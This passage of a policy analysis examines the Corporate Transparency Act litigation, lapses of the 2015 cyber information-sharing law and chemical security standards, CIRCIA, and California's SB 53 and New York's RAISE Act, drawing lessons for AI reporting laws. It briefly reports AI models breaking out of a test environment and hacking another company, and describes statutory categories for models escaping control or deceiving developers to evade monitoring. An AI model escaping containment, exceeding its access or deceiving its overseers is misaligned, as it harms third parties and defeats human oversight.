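The Supreme Court acted on an emergency request that the Justice Department had filed in the last weeks of the Biden administration, as Butler Eagle's *Supreme Court allows small business registration rule to take effect* reported. The justices gave no reasons. They may have expected the act to survive, or they may have disliked a single judge blocking a federal law nationwide. In June 2025, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Court held that judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. A future challenger to an AI reporting rule would therefore find it harder to block the rule for every other developer too.

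### When a required report is an unreasonable search

On March 3, 2025, the day after the Treasury stopped enforcing the rule, Judge Robert Jonker of Michigan ruled against it on different grounds, finding that forcing owners to report on themselves was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment.

The main precedent was *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*, a 1974 Supreme Court case. The Treasury had ordered banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, along with the customer's name, address, occupation and social security number. The Court upheld the requirement because the information was "sufficiently described and limited in nature" and because Congress had a reasonable basis for thinking that people misused transactions of that kind. It also considered what the Treasury's regulations required, although the statute allowed much more.

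*Shultz* has limits. The banks were reporting on transactions they had taken part in. The Court did not decide whether their customers had a valid objection, because none of the customers who sued had claimed to make cash transactions large enough to be reported. Burke pointed out that the Court also had not considered the commerce power.

Jonker accepted the *Shultz* test but thought the Corporate Transparency Act failed it, according to the extracts in *W.D.Mich.: Corporate Transparency Act reporting requirements are an unreasonable search*. Anyone can tell whether a transaction exceeds $10,000, but an owner must study private agreements to judge who has "substantial control". Regulators had supervised banks closely for decades, while an ordinary small business had no reason to expect such attention. The bank rule also singled out large transactions as more suspicious. By contrast, Jonker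 thought the 2021 act's exemptions spared the biggest companies and left the cost to those least able to pay it. He put that cost at almost $22 billion in the first year, or about $670 for each existing company.

Judges elsewhere were less receptive. A court in Maine entered judgment for the government in February 2025, according to Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm that tracked the cases.

### The appeals court's answer

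The government appealed Burke's ruling to the Eleventh Circuit in *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*. A unanimous panel reversed the ruling on December 16, 2025, in an opinion by Brasher (2025). The Treasury had exempted domestic companies by then, but only in an interim rule, and both sides agreed that the case should continue.

On the commerce power, Brasher disagreed with Burke about what the act regulated. He read it as leaving state incorporation law alone and applying only to existing companies, which had to keep their reports up to date for as long as they operated. He considered running a company under hidden ownership an economic activity, since companies exist to make money. The plaintiffs had not identified any reporting company that did no business, and Winkles's two companies had annual sales of about $8 million and $5 million. In Brasher's view,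 Congress could reasonably conclude that anonymous companies, taken together, substantially affected interstate commerce.

This is the more natural reading of an act that requires continual updates, but Burke's objection has some merit. The exemption for inactive companies covered only those that existed by January 1, 2020, so someone who registered a company in 2022 and never used it would still have had to report. Brasher thought such an owner could challenge the act separately as it applied to that company. Winkles and the association had challenged the whole act on its face, which is much harder to do successfully, and a few odd cases were not enough to defeat the act.

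The panel also rejected the Fourth Amendment claim. The report was no more detailed than the one in *Shultz*, and every company that met the definition had to file the same one, so officials could not single out any of them. Brasher also cited the limits on sharing and the regular audits of how the Treasury used the data. The challengers had raised free speech and self-incrimination claims in their original complaint but argued neither on appeal. The decision therefore does not address whether a compulsory report to a government office is compelled speech.

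### How the Treasury emptied the act

Congress let the Secretary of the Treasury add exemptions for "any entity or class of entities" if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agree that reports from those entities would not serve the public interest and "would not be highly useful" against financial crime. FinCEN did not use this power in its first rule, in 2022. In March 2025, the new administration used it to exempt every domestic company and the American owners of foreign companies.

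A final rule made the exemption permanent on August 14, 2026. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent called the old requirement burdensome for "millions of law-abiding business owners" and said removing it would not compromise national security. FinCEN also plans to delete the information Americans have already reported.

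The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026) gives FinCEN's estimate that about 28,000 foreign companies will have to report in the first year. The annual cost of reporting falls from about $9 billion to about $22 million.

Opponents of the act still wanted the Supreme Court to strike it down. Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told* reported the National Small Business Association's argument that a later administration could otherwise bring back domestic reporting. West Virginia and 24 other states supported the association's petition. The Texas challengers also filed a petition, because the Fifth Circuit had put their appeal on hold in August 2025 while the Treasury finished its rule.

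The Department of Justice urged the Court not to hear the association's case, defended the act only as applied to foreign companies, and chided the association for its "refusal to take 'yes' for an answer". The Court turned down both petitions on October 5, 2026, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reported. The Eleventh Circuit's decision therefore stands, but it binds only the courts in its three states, because the Court's refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on the act.

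Three weeks later, on October 27, a different group of states sued in Oregon to restore the reports. The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026) describes the complaint, in which 20 states and the District of Columbia accuse the Treasury of repealing an act of Congress by regulation. They want the court to cancel the exemption and stop the deletion, which FinCEN has promised to complete by February 2027. The Treasury is now accused of overreach for ending the reports, as Congress was earlier for requiring them.

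The states' best evidence is the number of companies exempted. Congress found in 2021 that collecting ownership information would help law enforcement, and it is hard to believe that Congress meant to let three officials decide that almost none of that information would help. The phrase "any entity or class of entities" best supports the Treasury, because it doesn't limit how many companies can be exempted. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge will interpret that phrase without deferring to the Treasury, but the act plainly leaves some judgment to the Secretary. The exemption remained in force in early December 2026, with no known ruling on the states' complaint.

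### What caused the collapse

The change of administration was the immediate cause. By mid-February 2025, no nationwide court order blocked the rule, and companies had a new deadline of March 21. But the Treasury chose not to punish American companies for missing the deadline, a decision it announced on March 2.

Legal weakness explains less of the act's fate than the number of lawsuits suggests. Trial judges disagreed, but the act won its only decided appeal, and the Supreme Court lifted the one nationwide injunction that reached it. The litigation mattered mostly because of its timing. The Texas injunction of December 2024 delayed the main deadline until officials who disliked the rule had taken over. FinCEN had made this possible by taking until September 2022 to issue the rule and then giving existing companies until 2025 to file. If most companies had filed by the end of 2023, the new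 administration would have had to justify abandoning a working database.

Confusion over deadlines made the rule more unpopular. Montana Secretary of State Christi Jacobsen, who supported a legal challenge, accused the Biden administration of botching the rollout and failing to inform businesses in her state. An owner who hurried to file on Christmas Eve learned two days later that the filing had been unnecessary. But the Treasury could have dealt with the confusion by setting one distant deadline and advertising it.

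The number of small businesses covered best explains why the new administration wanted to end the rule. FinCEN's estimate works out to about 75,000 companies per House district. Their owners would notice the paperwork and the threat of prison, but few people would notice when the database helped catch a money launderer. Covering so many companies also gave the act's opponents a $22 billion cost to cite and many potential plaintiffs.

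Breadth can't be the whole explanation, because President Trump also ended the AI mandate, which covered at most 15 companies. The chemical weapons declarations have lasted, perhaps partly because the industry's main trade group supported the treaty. The Corporate Transparency Act's supporters were mostly police, banks and anti-corruption groups, who would benefit from reports that others had to file.

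The exemption clause let the administration remove the reporting duty without going to Congress. Had the clause not existed, the Treasury could still have declined to enforce the act, but companies would have remained legally bound to report, and a later administration could have resumed enforcement without writing a new rule.

### What carries over to AI developers

A federal AI reporting law would face much less doubt about Congress's power. Frontier developers buy chips, rent data centers and sell their services across state lines, so they are clearly engaged in interstate commerce already. A drafter can still follow Burke's suggestion and limit the duty to developers engaged in interstate commerce. This would take one clause and exclude almost no developers. If the clause counts buying as well as selling, it would also cover a company that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally.

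The Fourth Amendment argument deserves more attention because AI developers, like most small businesses and unlike banks, don't have a long history of close federal supervision. Under *Shultz*, a reporting rule is easier to defend if it has a fixed list of contents and a clear trigger. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a clear trigger, like the $10,000 line, while a duty to report any "concerning" behavior by a model would require the same sort of guesswork as "substantial control". It is also safer to ask every company the same questions. The 2024 draft of the AI mandate let officials ask each company almost anything, and a judge who followed Brasher might have found that harder to approve than a standard form.

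A report that Larkfield's model weights had been stolen would mainly concern the company's own property and security. A report naming a customer who had misused the model would raise the question *Shultz* left open, whether the person described in a company's report can object to it. Burke and Jonker both stressed that owners had to inform a bureau that investigates crime, so Larkfield would have a weaker complaint about reporting to a safety office, particularly if a use limitation kept that office from passing its reports to prosecutors.

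A rule for a handful of wealthy developers would avoid most of the act's political troubles. It would not impose billions of dollars in paperwork costs or threaten the owner of a hair salon with prison. The states that backed the challengers objected mainly that the act intruded on their traditional control over company formation, and a rule for AI developers would not affect that control.

Covering only a small group carries a different risk. Under Burke's order, the government lost only a tiny share of the reports it expected. If an AI rule covered five developers and one won a ruling that the rule could not apply to it, the government would lose reports from a fifth of them, possibly from the one with the most capable model.

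Drafters of an AI reporting law have most reason to change the act's exemption clause. An agency needs some power to exempt companies that an outdated threshold covers, but Congress could forbid it to exempt the largest developers, or make any exemption lapse after a year unless Congress approves it. The statute should also state how long the government must keep the reports. Otherwise, officials who end the reporting can delete the evidence of whether it was useful, as FinCEN now plans to do.

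## Expiry dates in cybersecurity and chemical security laws

Treasury officials used a power Congress had given them to strip the Corporate Transparency Act of most of its effect, but a law with a sunset clause can end without any official acting. Congress put such clauses in two security laws under which companies gave the government sensitive information: the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and the law behind the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. Both laws had broad bipartisan support. The cyber law has lapsed twice since September 2025. The chemical standards lapsed in July 2023, and Congress had not revived them as of September 2026.

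### What legislators buy with an expiry date

An expiry date can win over hesitant legislators. Lawfare explains the 2015 act's expiry date as a response to concerns about the powers in the act. Those concerns were mostly about privacy and what the government might do with the information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

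As a law's expiry date approaches, supporters need votes to renew it, and a skeptic can demand changes in return for helping them. That bargaining power can also end a program that nearly everyone wants to keep. The Senate passes many uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent, which saves days of debate, but any one senator can object. A committee chair can also decline to schedule a vote. If time is short, either one can cause a law to lapse without persuading any colleague that it is bad.

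An expiry date can also discourage companies from investing in compliance while the law is still in force. A reporting system needs trained staff, legal advice and software, and a manager who thinks the law may be gone in a year has reason to put off paying for them. If the law did expire, the first companies to comply would have spent the most on a duty that no longer existed.

### A voluntary channel and its protections

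The 2015 act allowed companies to share information about cyberattacks and defenses against them with the federal government and with one another, but it did not require anyone to report. A company could, for example, pass on the address of a malicious website or describe a new method of breaking into a network. Before sharing anything, it had to remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

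Company lawyers had often advised against sharing such details, so Congress wrote protections against the consequences they feared:

- Nobody could successfully sue a company for sharing information, or for monitoring its own networks, in the ways the act allowed.
- Competitors could exchange threat information without breaking antitrust law.
- The information was exempt from FOIA and from state public-records laws.
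- Governments could not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, although they could draw on it when writing general cybersecurity rules.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the initials CISA with the 2015 act, runs the main federal channel. Participants in its Automated Indicator Sharing program connect a computer to the agency's server, which automatically sends them new warnings.

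By the time the act came up for renewal, auditors had largely answered the privacy concerns of 2015. *Cybersecurity* (2025), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, concluded that the act had helped information sharing and cited inspectors' findings that agencies removed personal details before passing information on. The Congressional Research Service noted that recent inspections had found no personal information shared in violation of the act.

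The usefulness of the federal channel was less certain. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that wanted Congress to let the act expire, noted that the number of non-federal participants sharing through it had fallen from 304 in 2020 to fewer than 90 in late 2024. It argued that industry groups and commercial services supplied better information, because their analysts checked it and explained what it meant for a particular bank or power company. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's sharing group, replied to such criticism that sharing had grown substantially under the act and that the number of indicators was the wrong measure of success. Both could be right, because the act also protected companies that shared with each other, so the law could remain useful even if the federal server declined.

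### Two lapses and a senator's condition

The act expired on September 30, 2025, just as a government shutdown began. Congress has since renewed it only for short periods (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025; Inside Privacy; DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The act expired | None |
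| November 12, 2025 | Congress revived it | January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | It expired again | None |
| February 3, 2026 | Congress revived it | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2, 2026 | Congress extended it before it could lapse | December 11, 2026 |

The first lapse lasted six weeks and the second only a few days. All three renewals came in spending bills, so the protections depended on whether Congress could agree on the budget. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that this pattern left companies unsure whether they could rely on the act and made it hard to plan long-term information sharing.

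Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, chairs the committee responsible for the act and has blocked a longer renewal. He wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said it would outlaw "sending the FBI to Facebook and threatening them". His complaint is partly about the agency CISA, which tried under President Biden to influence how platforms moderated posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work infringed on free speech.

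Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the agency with the law that shares its initials. Peters has sponsored two bills to extend the law through September 2035. In 2025, Paul canceled a committee session at which Peters expected a vote on renewal.

Paul's concern about government pressure on speech is serious, and a skeptical chair may get few better chances to act on it. But the 2015 act gives officials no power over social media posts, so the dispute has done little to improve the act, parts of which do need revision. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that the act's definitions should cover distillation attacks, in which someone trains a rival AI model on the answers of another company's model. Daniel wanted a medium-term renewal of the existing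 text to give Congress time to revise it.

Almost everyone else involved wants a long extension. The House Homeland Security Committee approved one unanimously in 2025, and Trump administration officials have asked for a renewal without conditions. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups wrote to the leaders of the armed services committees on November 1, 2026, asking for a ten-year extension. They argued that defenders had to share warnings faster because advanced AI systems could now find and exploit software flaws so quickly. The House version of the annual defense bill contained a ten-year extension, but the Senate version did not. Without another vote, the act will expire on December 11, 2026, the same day as the Defense Production Act.

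### Whether companies stopped sharing

The largest reported fall in threat sharing comes from an opinion article CyberScoop published during the first lapse, *CISA's expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration*. Michael Centrella of the security company SecurityScorecard wrote that the volume of threat indicators shared through formal channels had dropped by more than 70 percent. He cited "preliminary data" from industry groups and federal partners but did not name them or give the comparison period. He also reported that some industry groups were taking 24 to 48 hours longer to send out alerts.

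A fall of that size is possible, but it might not mean that many companies had stopped sharing. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that the federal program handled about 1 million indicators in 2023 and more than 10 million in 2024, and that one private company supplied 89 percent of the 2024 total. All other participants together contributed about 1.1 million in 2024, roughly the size of the whole program a year earlier. If that one company alone had paused its feed on its lawyers' advice, the total would have fallen by 89 percent.

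The same problem affects an earlier figure that critics of the act often cite. Sharing through the program fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, while the law was in force. The American Security Project, a think tank that supports renewal, puts the fall at 96 percent and attributes it to one federal agency that stopped contributing.

Daniel, by contrast, had not seen "too much change" in sharing a year after the first lapse, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. He had noticed fewer alerts from CISA but blamed cuts to its staff and budget. His members had already built their systems and agreements and could keep using them at little extra cost, while a company that had yet to build anything would have had more reason to wait.

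This is some evidence for the argument about investment, although it comes from one well-placed observer with an interest in renewal. It also suggests that expiring very early would harm a new AI reporting law more than a brief lapse would harm an established one, because in the new law's first years every developer would still be deciding how much to spend on detecting and documenting incidents.

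### What stopped at chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards were mandatory, so their lapse had a more obvious effect. Any facility that held more than a set quantity of any of over 300 chemicals, including chlorine, had to report it to CISA. The agency decided which facilities were at high risk of theft or attack. According to FOX 4's *US government eager to renew powers*, about 3,200 facilities were in this group, including farm suppliers, plastics factories and drug makers as well as chemical companies. They had to follow a security plan that the agency had approved, which made this part of the program closer to licensing than to reporting.

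In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program for two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), on July 26 the Senate blocked a motion to consider the bill, shortly before its summer recess, and the program's authority expired on July 28. Senator Rand Paul had objected to the motion.

CISA could no longer require facilities to report their chemicals or follow their security plans, and it stopped inspections. CISA's *Reporting Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) Incidents* encouraged facilities to keep their security measures in place and offered them voluntary help.

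The agency also stopped checking the names of workers with access to dangerous chemicals against the government's terrorist watchlist. It had been checking about 9,000 names a month, so CISA estimated that facilities made decisions about some 36,000 people without a check in the first four months. Over the life of the program, the checks had identified more than ten people with possible ties to terrorism. A skeptic could fairly ask whether so few matches justified so many checks, and a supporter could answer that stopping one attacker from getting inside a chlorine plant would justify them. An expiry date is supposed to make legislators settle such questions, but the Senate never considered the House bill.

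Three years later, the Government Accountability Office was still looking for a partial substitute. *Chemical Security*, its September 2026 report, recommended that the Department of Homeland Security provide options for voluntary vetting. According to the report, 89 million people lived or worked near a facility with high-risk chemicals in 2025.

The Chemical Weapons Convention rules cover some of the same plants but have no expiry date. A factory that made 40 tonnes of phosgene a year could stop reporting it to CISA in August 2023, but still had to declare it to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Because the declaration rules had no expiry date, no senator could have ended them by objecting to a motion just before a recess. The treaty also gave Congress an extra reason to keep the declarations, so the absence of an expiry date does not fully explain why they lasted.

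### CIRCIA and the missing rule

Congress took another approach in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which created a mandatory reporting duty with no expiry date. Companies in sectors such as energy, finance and communications will have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The law also has some of the most detailed limits in any American reporting statute on how reported information may be used. As of November 10, 2026, nobody had to file a report under CIRCIA yet, because the duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect.

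The delay began with the definition of a "covered entity", the term for a company that had to report. Congress required only that a covered entity be in a critical infrastructure sector and meet whatever definition CISA's director adopted. The agency's April 2024 draft covered most companies in those sectors that exceeded the federal size limits for a small business, plus some smaller ones that met industry-specific tests. CISA estimated that the draft would cover about 316,000 entities, more than 20,000 times the maximum number the AI mandate would have covered.

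Many commenters on the draft wanted a narrower scope, a lighter burden, clearer terms, and a better fit with other federal reporting duties, according to the agency's summary in Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The case for narrowing the rule was that the government gains little from thousands of reports about companies whose failure would hardly affect the public. The case against was that attackers often try a method on a smaller company first, so officials would miss early warnings if only the largest companies had to report.

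A challenge to CISA's authority to issue the final rule would be difficult, because the statute explicitly leaves the definition to the director and *Loper Bright* allows Congress to delegate such decisions. But Congress also postponed the argument over the hardest political question by leaving it to CISA. CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 4, 2025, and the final rule did not reach the White House budget office for review until about October 2, 2026. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributed part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security.

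Lobbying continued during the review. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* told companies that they had a last chance to influence the rule. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting it to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). The rule was still awaiting review in November, though CISA had meanwhile added questions about attackers' techniques to its existing report form (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

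CIRCIA has no expiry date, but more than four years after it passed, it had still produced no mandatory reports. An AI law could avoid this delay by putting the threshold, the deadline and the basic contents of a report in the statute, with a starting date that applies whether or not the agency has finished its rules. The agency could adjust the details later.

### How CIRCIA limits the use of a report

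Suppose CIRCIA's reporting duty is in force and covers Larkfield, and the company reports the theft of its model weights. Under the text in PolicyRisk's *Information Shared with or Provided to the Federal Government*, federal officials may use the report only for cybersecurity, identifying a threat or vulnerability, responding to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, protecting children, and investigating or prosecuting crimes arising from the incident or certain other listed offenses. CISA must review the report immediately and, where useful, send other companies a warning that does not identify Larkfield.

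The report is exempt from FOIA and from state and local public-records laws. Larkfield keeps its trade-secret protection and any legal privilege. Nobody can sue the company merely for filing the report, and no court or regulator may receive the report as evidence. The same applies to drafts and emails that staff created solely to prepare it.

Despite these protections, a customer who sues Larkfield over the theft, claiming careless security, can still demand the server logs and the security team's ordinary records, because the company did not create them solely for the report. The customer has to prove the case as if no report existed. This seems a fair balance, since the report neither harms Larkfield nor lets it hide existing evidence.

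Federal, state, local and tribal governments also may not regulate or punish Larkfield using information about the incident that they obtained "solely through reporting" to CISA. A state privacy regulator that learns of the theft from a newspaper or an employee can investigate as usual. It can also use lessons from the reports to write general cybersecurity rules.

The ban on using a report against the company that filed it does not apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting duty by filing with CISA. The reasoning is that such a regulator would otherwise have received its own report and could have acted on it. Companies want both the ban's protection and a single report that satisfies many agencies, but each agency that accepts the shared report becomes exempt from the ban. An AI law could keep the ban for the section describing the theft and its causes, and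 let other regulators use only the facts that their own rules already require.

CIRCIA shows that Congress can write a general limit into a mandatory reporting law, though no company has yet tested that limit in court. The 1998 chemical weapons act has no comparable limit, and neither did the 2024 draft of the AI mandate.

### Ways to force a review without a lapse

Legislators can require evidence about a law without giving it an expiry date. The 2015 act required inspectors general to report on it every two years, and those reports supplied many of the figures that both sides used in the renewal debate. They would have been just as useful if the act had been permanent. However, a review requirement is easy to ignore, and a skeptic who accepts one instead of an expiry date gives up leverage.

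| Design | What happens if Congress does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The duty ends | One objector may be able to end it |
| Mandatory review | The duty continues | Legislators can ignore the findings |
| Automatic short extensions | The duty continues for a fixed period | Without a limit, the law is permanent in practice |
| Renewal by the agency | The duty ends unless officials renew it | Officials who dislike the rule can let it end |
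| Expiry of one power | That power ends and the rest continues | Drafters must choose the right power |

If a law with automatic extensions reached its expiry date without a vote, it would continue for, say, six months at a time, up to a total of two years. A single senator could not cause a sudden lapse, but supporters would still have to win a vote eventually. Congress could also write a fast-track procedure into the law, with limited debate and a guaranteed vote on renewal, much as the Congressional Review Act does for votes to cancel regulations. The guarantee would not be absolute, because the Senate can change its procedures later.

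President Trump's April 2025 order on energy regulation told agencies to add conditional expiry dates to their rules and let them extend each date by up to five years at a time. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission set a date of December 5, 2026 for various rules, then rescinded part of that decision. Chemical Facility Security News' *FERC Sends 'Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting' Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported in early November that the commission had sent the White House another rule on the subject, possibly to extend some of the dates. Agencies can respond faster than Congress, but relying on them to renew AI reporting rules would be risky because a new administration could end the duty to report just by missing a deadline.

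Lawmakers may do better to put an expiry date only on the power that skeptics fear most. In an AI law, that might be the power to demand answers to follow-up questions, which critics of the 2024 draft considered too open-ended. The basic duty to report a stolen model could be permanent. Skeptics could still bargain over the expiring power when it came up for renewal, and if renewal failed, the government would still receive reports of serious incidents.

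### Reports already in the government's files

When a law expires, the government still holds information that companies supplied under promises in that law. The 2015 act addresses this with a clause, in PolicyRisk's *Effective Period*, that keeps its protections in force for information the government obtained, and actions companies took, before the expiry date. For example, a company that shared a warning in August 2025 was still protected in October.

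The clause did not protect companies that shared information during the lapse. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025), the Department of Homeland Security said it would keep the sharing platform running, so companies could still send information but without the act's protection. One of Peters's bills would have covered the gap retroactively, but few lawyers would advise a client to rely on a bill that had not passed. An agency that keeps a reporting channel open during a lapse should at least warn companies which protections they have lost, and a well-drafted law would extend its protections to voluntary reports filed in that period.

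The chemical standards left a more troubling gap when they expired. Facilities had given CISA details of their weaknesses that would be useful to a terrorist, and the clause protecting those details expired with the rest of the law. CISA's web page for reporting leaks of this information stayed up, alongside the notice that its authority had ended. General exemptions in FOIA, such as the one for trade secrets, may still protect much of the material, but a company would prefer not to depend on how an official interprets them. Under *Monsanto*, a company that submitted secrets in return for an explicit promise of confidentiality might also claim compensation if the government later published them, but that would not make a plant's security plan secret again.

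An AI reporting law should therefore state that its confidentiality rules, limits on use and penalties for leaks last as long as the government holds the reports. It should also say whether companies must report incidents they discovered but had not yet reported when the law expired. If Larkfield discovered the theft on September 28, had 15 days to report it and the law expired on September 30, the company could argue that the duty ended before the report was due. A general federal statute preserves penalties already incurred under an expired law, but Larkfield would not yet have broken any rule. A sentence requiring a report on any incident discovered before expiry could settle the matter.

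When the reporting duty ends, companies may ask the government to delete their reports. Deletion would remove the risk of a leak, but it would also destroy evidence of the law's value, as with FinCEN's planned deletion. Keeping the reports for a fixed period, perhaps five years, would give legislators time to decide whether to revive the law. Access during that period would be limited to the original purposes and to auditors. Afterward, the agency could destroy the reports and keep only totals and anonymous summaries.

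## California's and New York's reporting laws for frontier developers

California legislators avoided a delay like CIRCIA's by writing the threshold, deadline and contents for incident reports into SB 53 itself. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027.

Both laws are milder versions of bills that governors refused to accept as written. The changes won over some opponents but also narrowed the range of incidents that developers must report. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, and California officials concluded that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

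### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. The first, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers had to be able to shut such a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. A developer who misjudged the risk could face a lawsuit, but this was not quite licensing, because no official had to approve a release.

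Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against the bill, as Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of experts for advice that became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

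Wiener built his second bill on that advice, as he announced in July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. It left out the first bill's ban on risky releases, its audits and its proposed regulatory board. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes these provisions as "politically rejected" and the new law as a disclosure of companies' intentions.

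Legislators removed two more powers from the bill that summer. In July, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a bill that required companies to send incident reports to the attorney general, who could also change the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. By September, the committee was describing a bill that sent the reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so developers would no longer report directly to the official who could sue them. The Department of Technology could only advise the Legislature on definitions, so no agency could extend the law to new companies without a legislative vote. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

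The definition of a reportable incident changed as well. SB 1047 covered any theft of model weights, escape or failure of controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
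- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. So the theft at Larkfield would not by itself trigger California's 15-day reporting deadline. The company would have to report it only once somebody had been hurt, too late for officials to give an early warning.

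### How New York's bill came to resemble California's

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still in committee. Like SB 1047, the act banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required reports of thefts and escapes that raised the risk of such harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

Governor Kathy Hochul complained that New York's RAISE Act would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it entirely with California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember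 Alex Bores, then agreed to adopt much of the California text but keep several of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | As in SB 53 |
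| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Theft of weights | Reportable if it raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it causes harm | Reportable if it raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it causes harm |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, for violations causing harm | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

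*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data law think tank, compares these state laws with the federal Obernolte–Trahan draft. It notes that the draft's definition of an incident, unlike the states', does not require actual harm.

### Which opponents came round

Newsom is the clearest example of a critic who changed his position, although SB 53 kept the defect he had named when he vetoed SB 1047. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it misses small, specialized models that are dangerous. He probably accepted SB 53 because it requires companies to disclose their precautions but doesn't dictate what those should be, and because his own experts had recommended that approach. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the experts' blueprint as favoring evidence and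 standardized disclosure over "prescriptive controls".

Anthropic gave SB 1047 only qualified support, saying its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but endorsed SB 53. OpenAI opposed both bills, then changed its position in August 2026 because of its own models' behavior.

Removing the release ban helped open-model developers, who might otherwise have had to answer for what strangers did with a downloaded model. New York also made it easier for them to report on models they no longer control. Under Hochul's approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer reporting on a model modified by an outsider may "describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge".

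Supporters of the stricter New York bill kept the 72-hour deadline, a dedicated state office and a higher penalty for repeat violations. Andrews describes the outcome in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* as a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The White House was the main opponent that concessions could not win over, because it objected to states regulating AI development at all.

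### Who sees what

Both laws require similar public documents. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year. Before or when releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report covering details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include a summary of their risk assessments. California lets companies redact trade secrets and security details if they explain what kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

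| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
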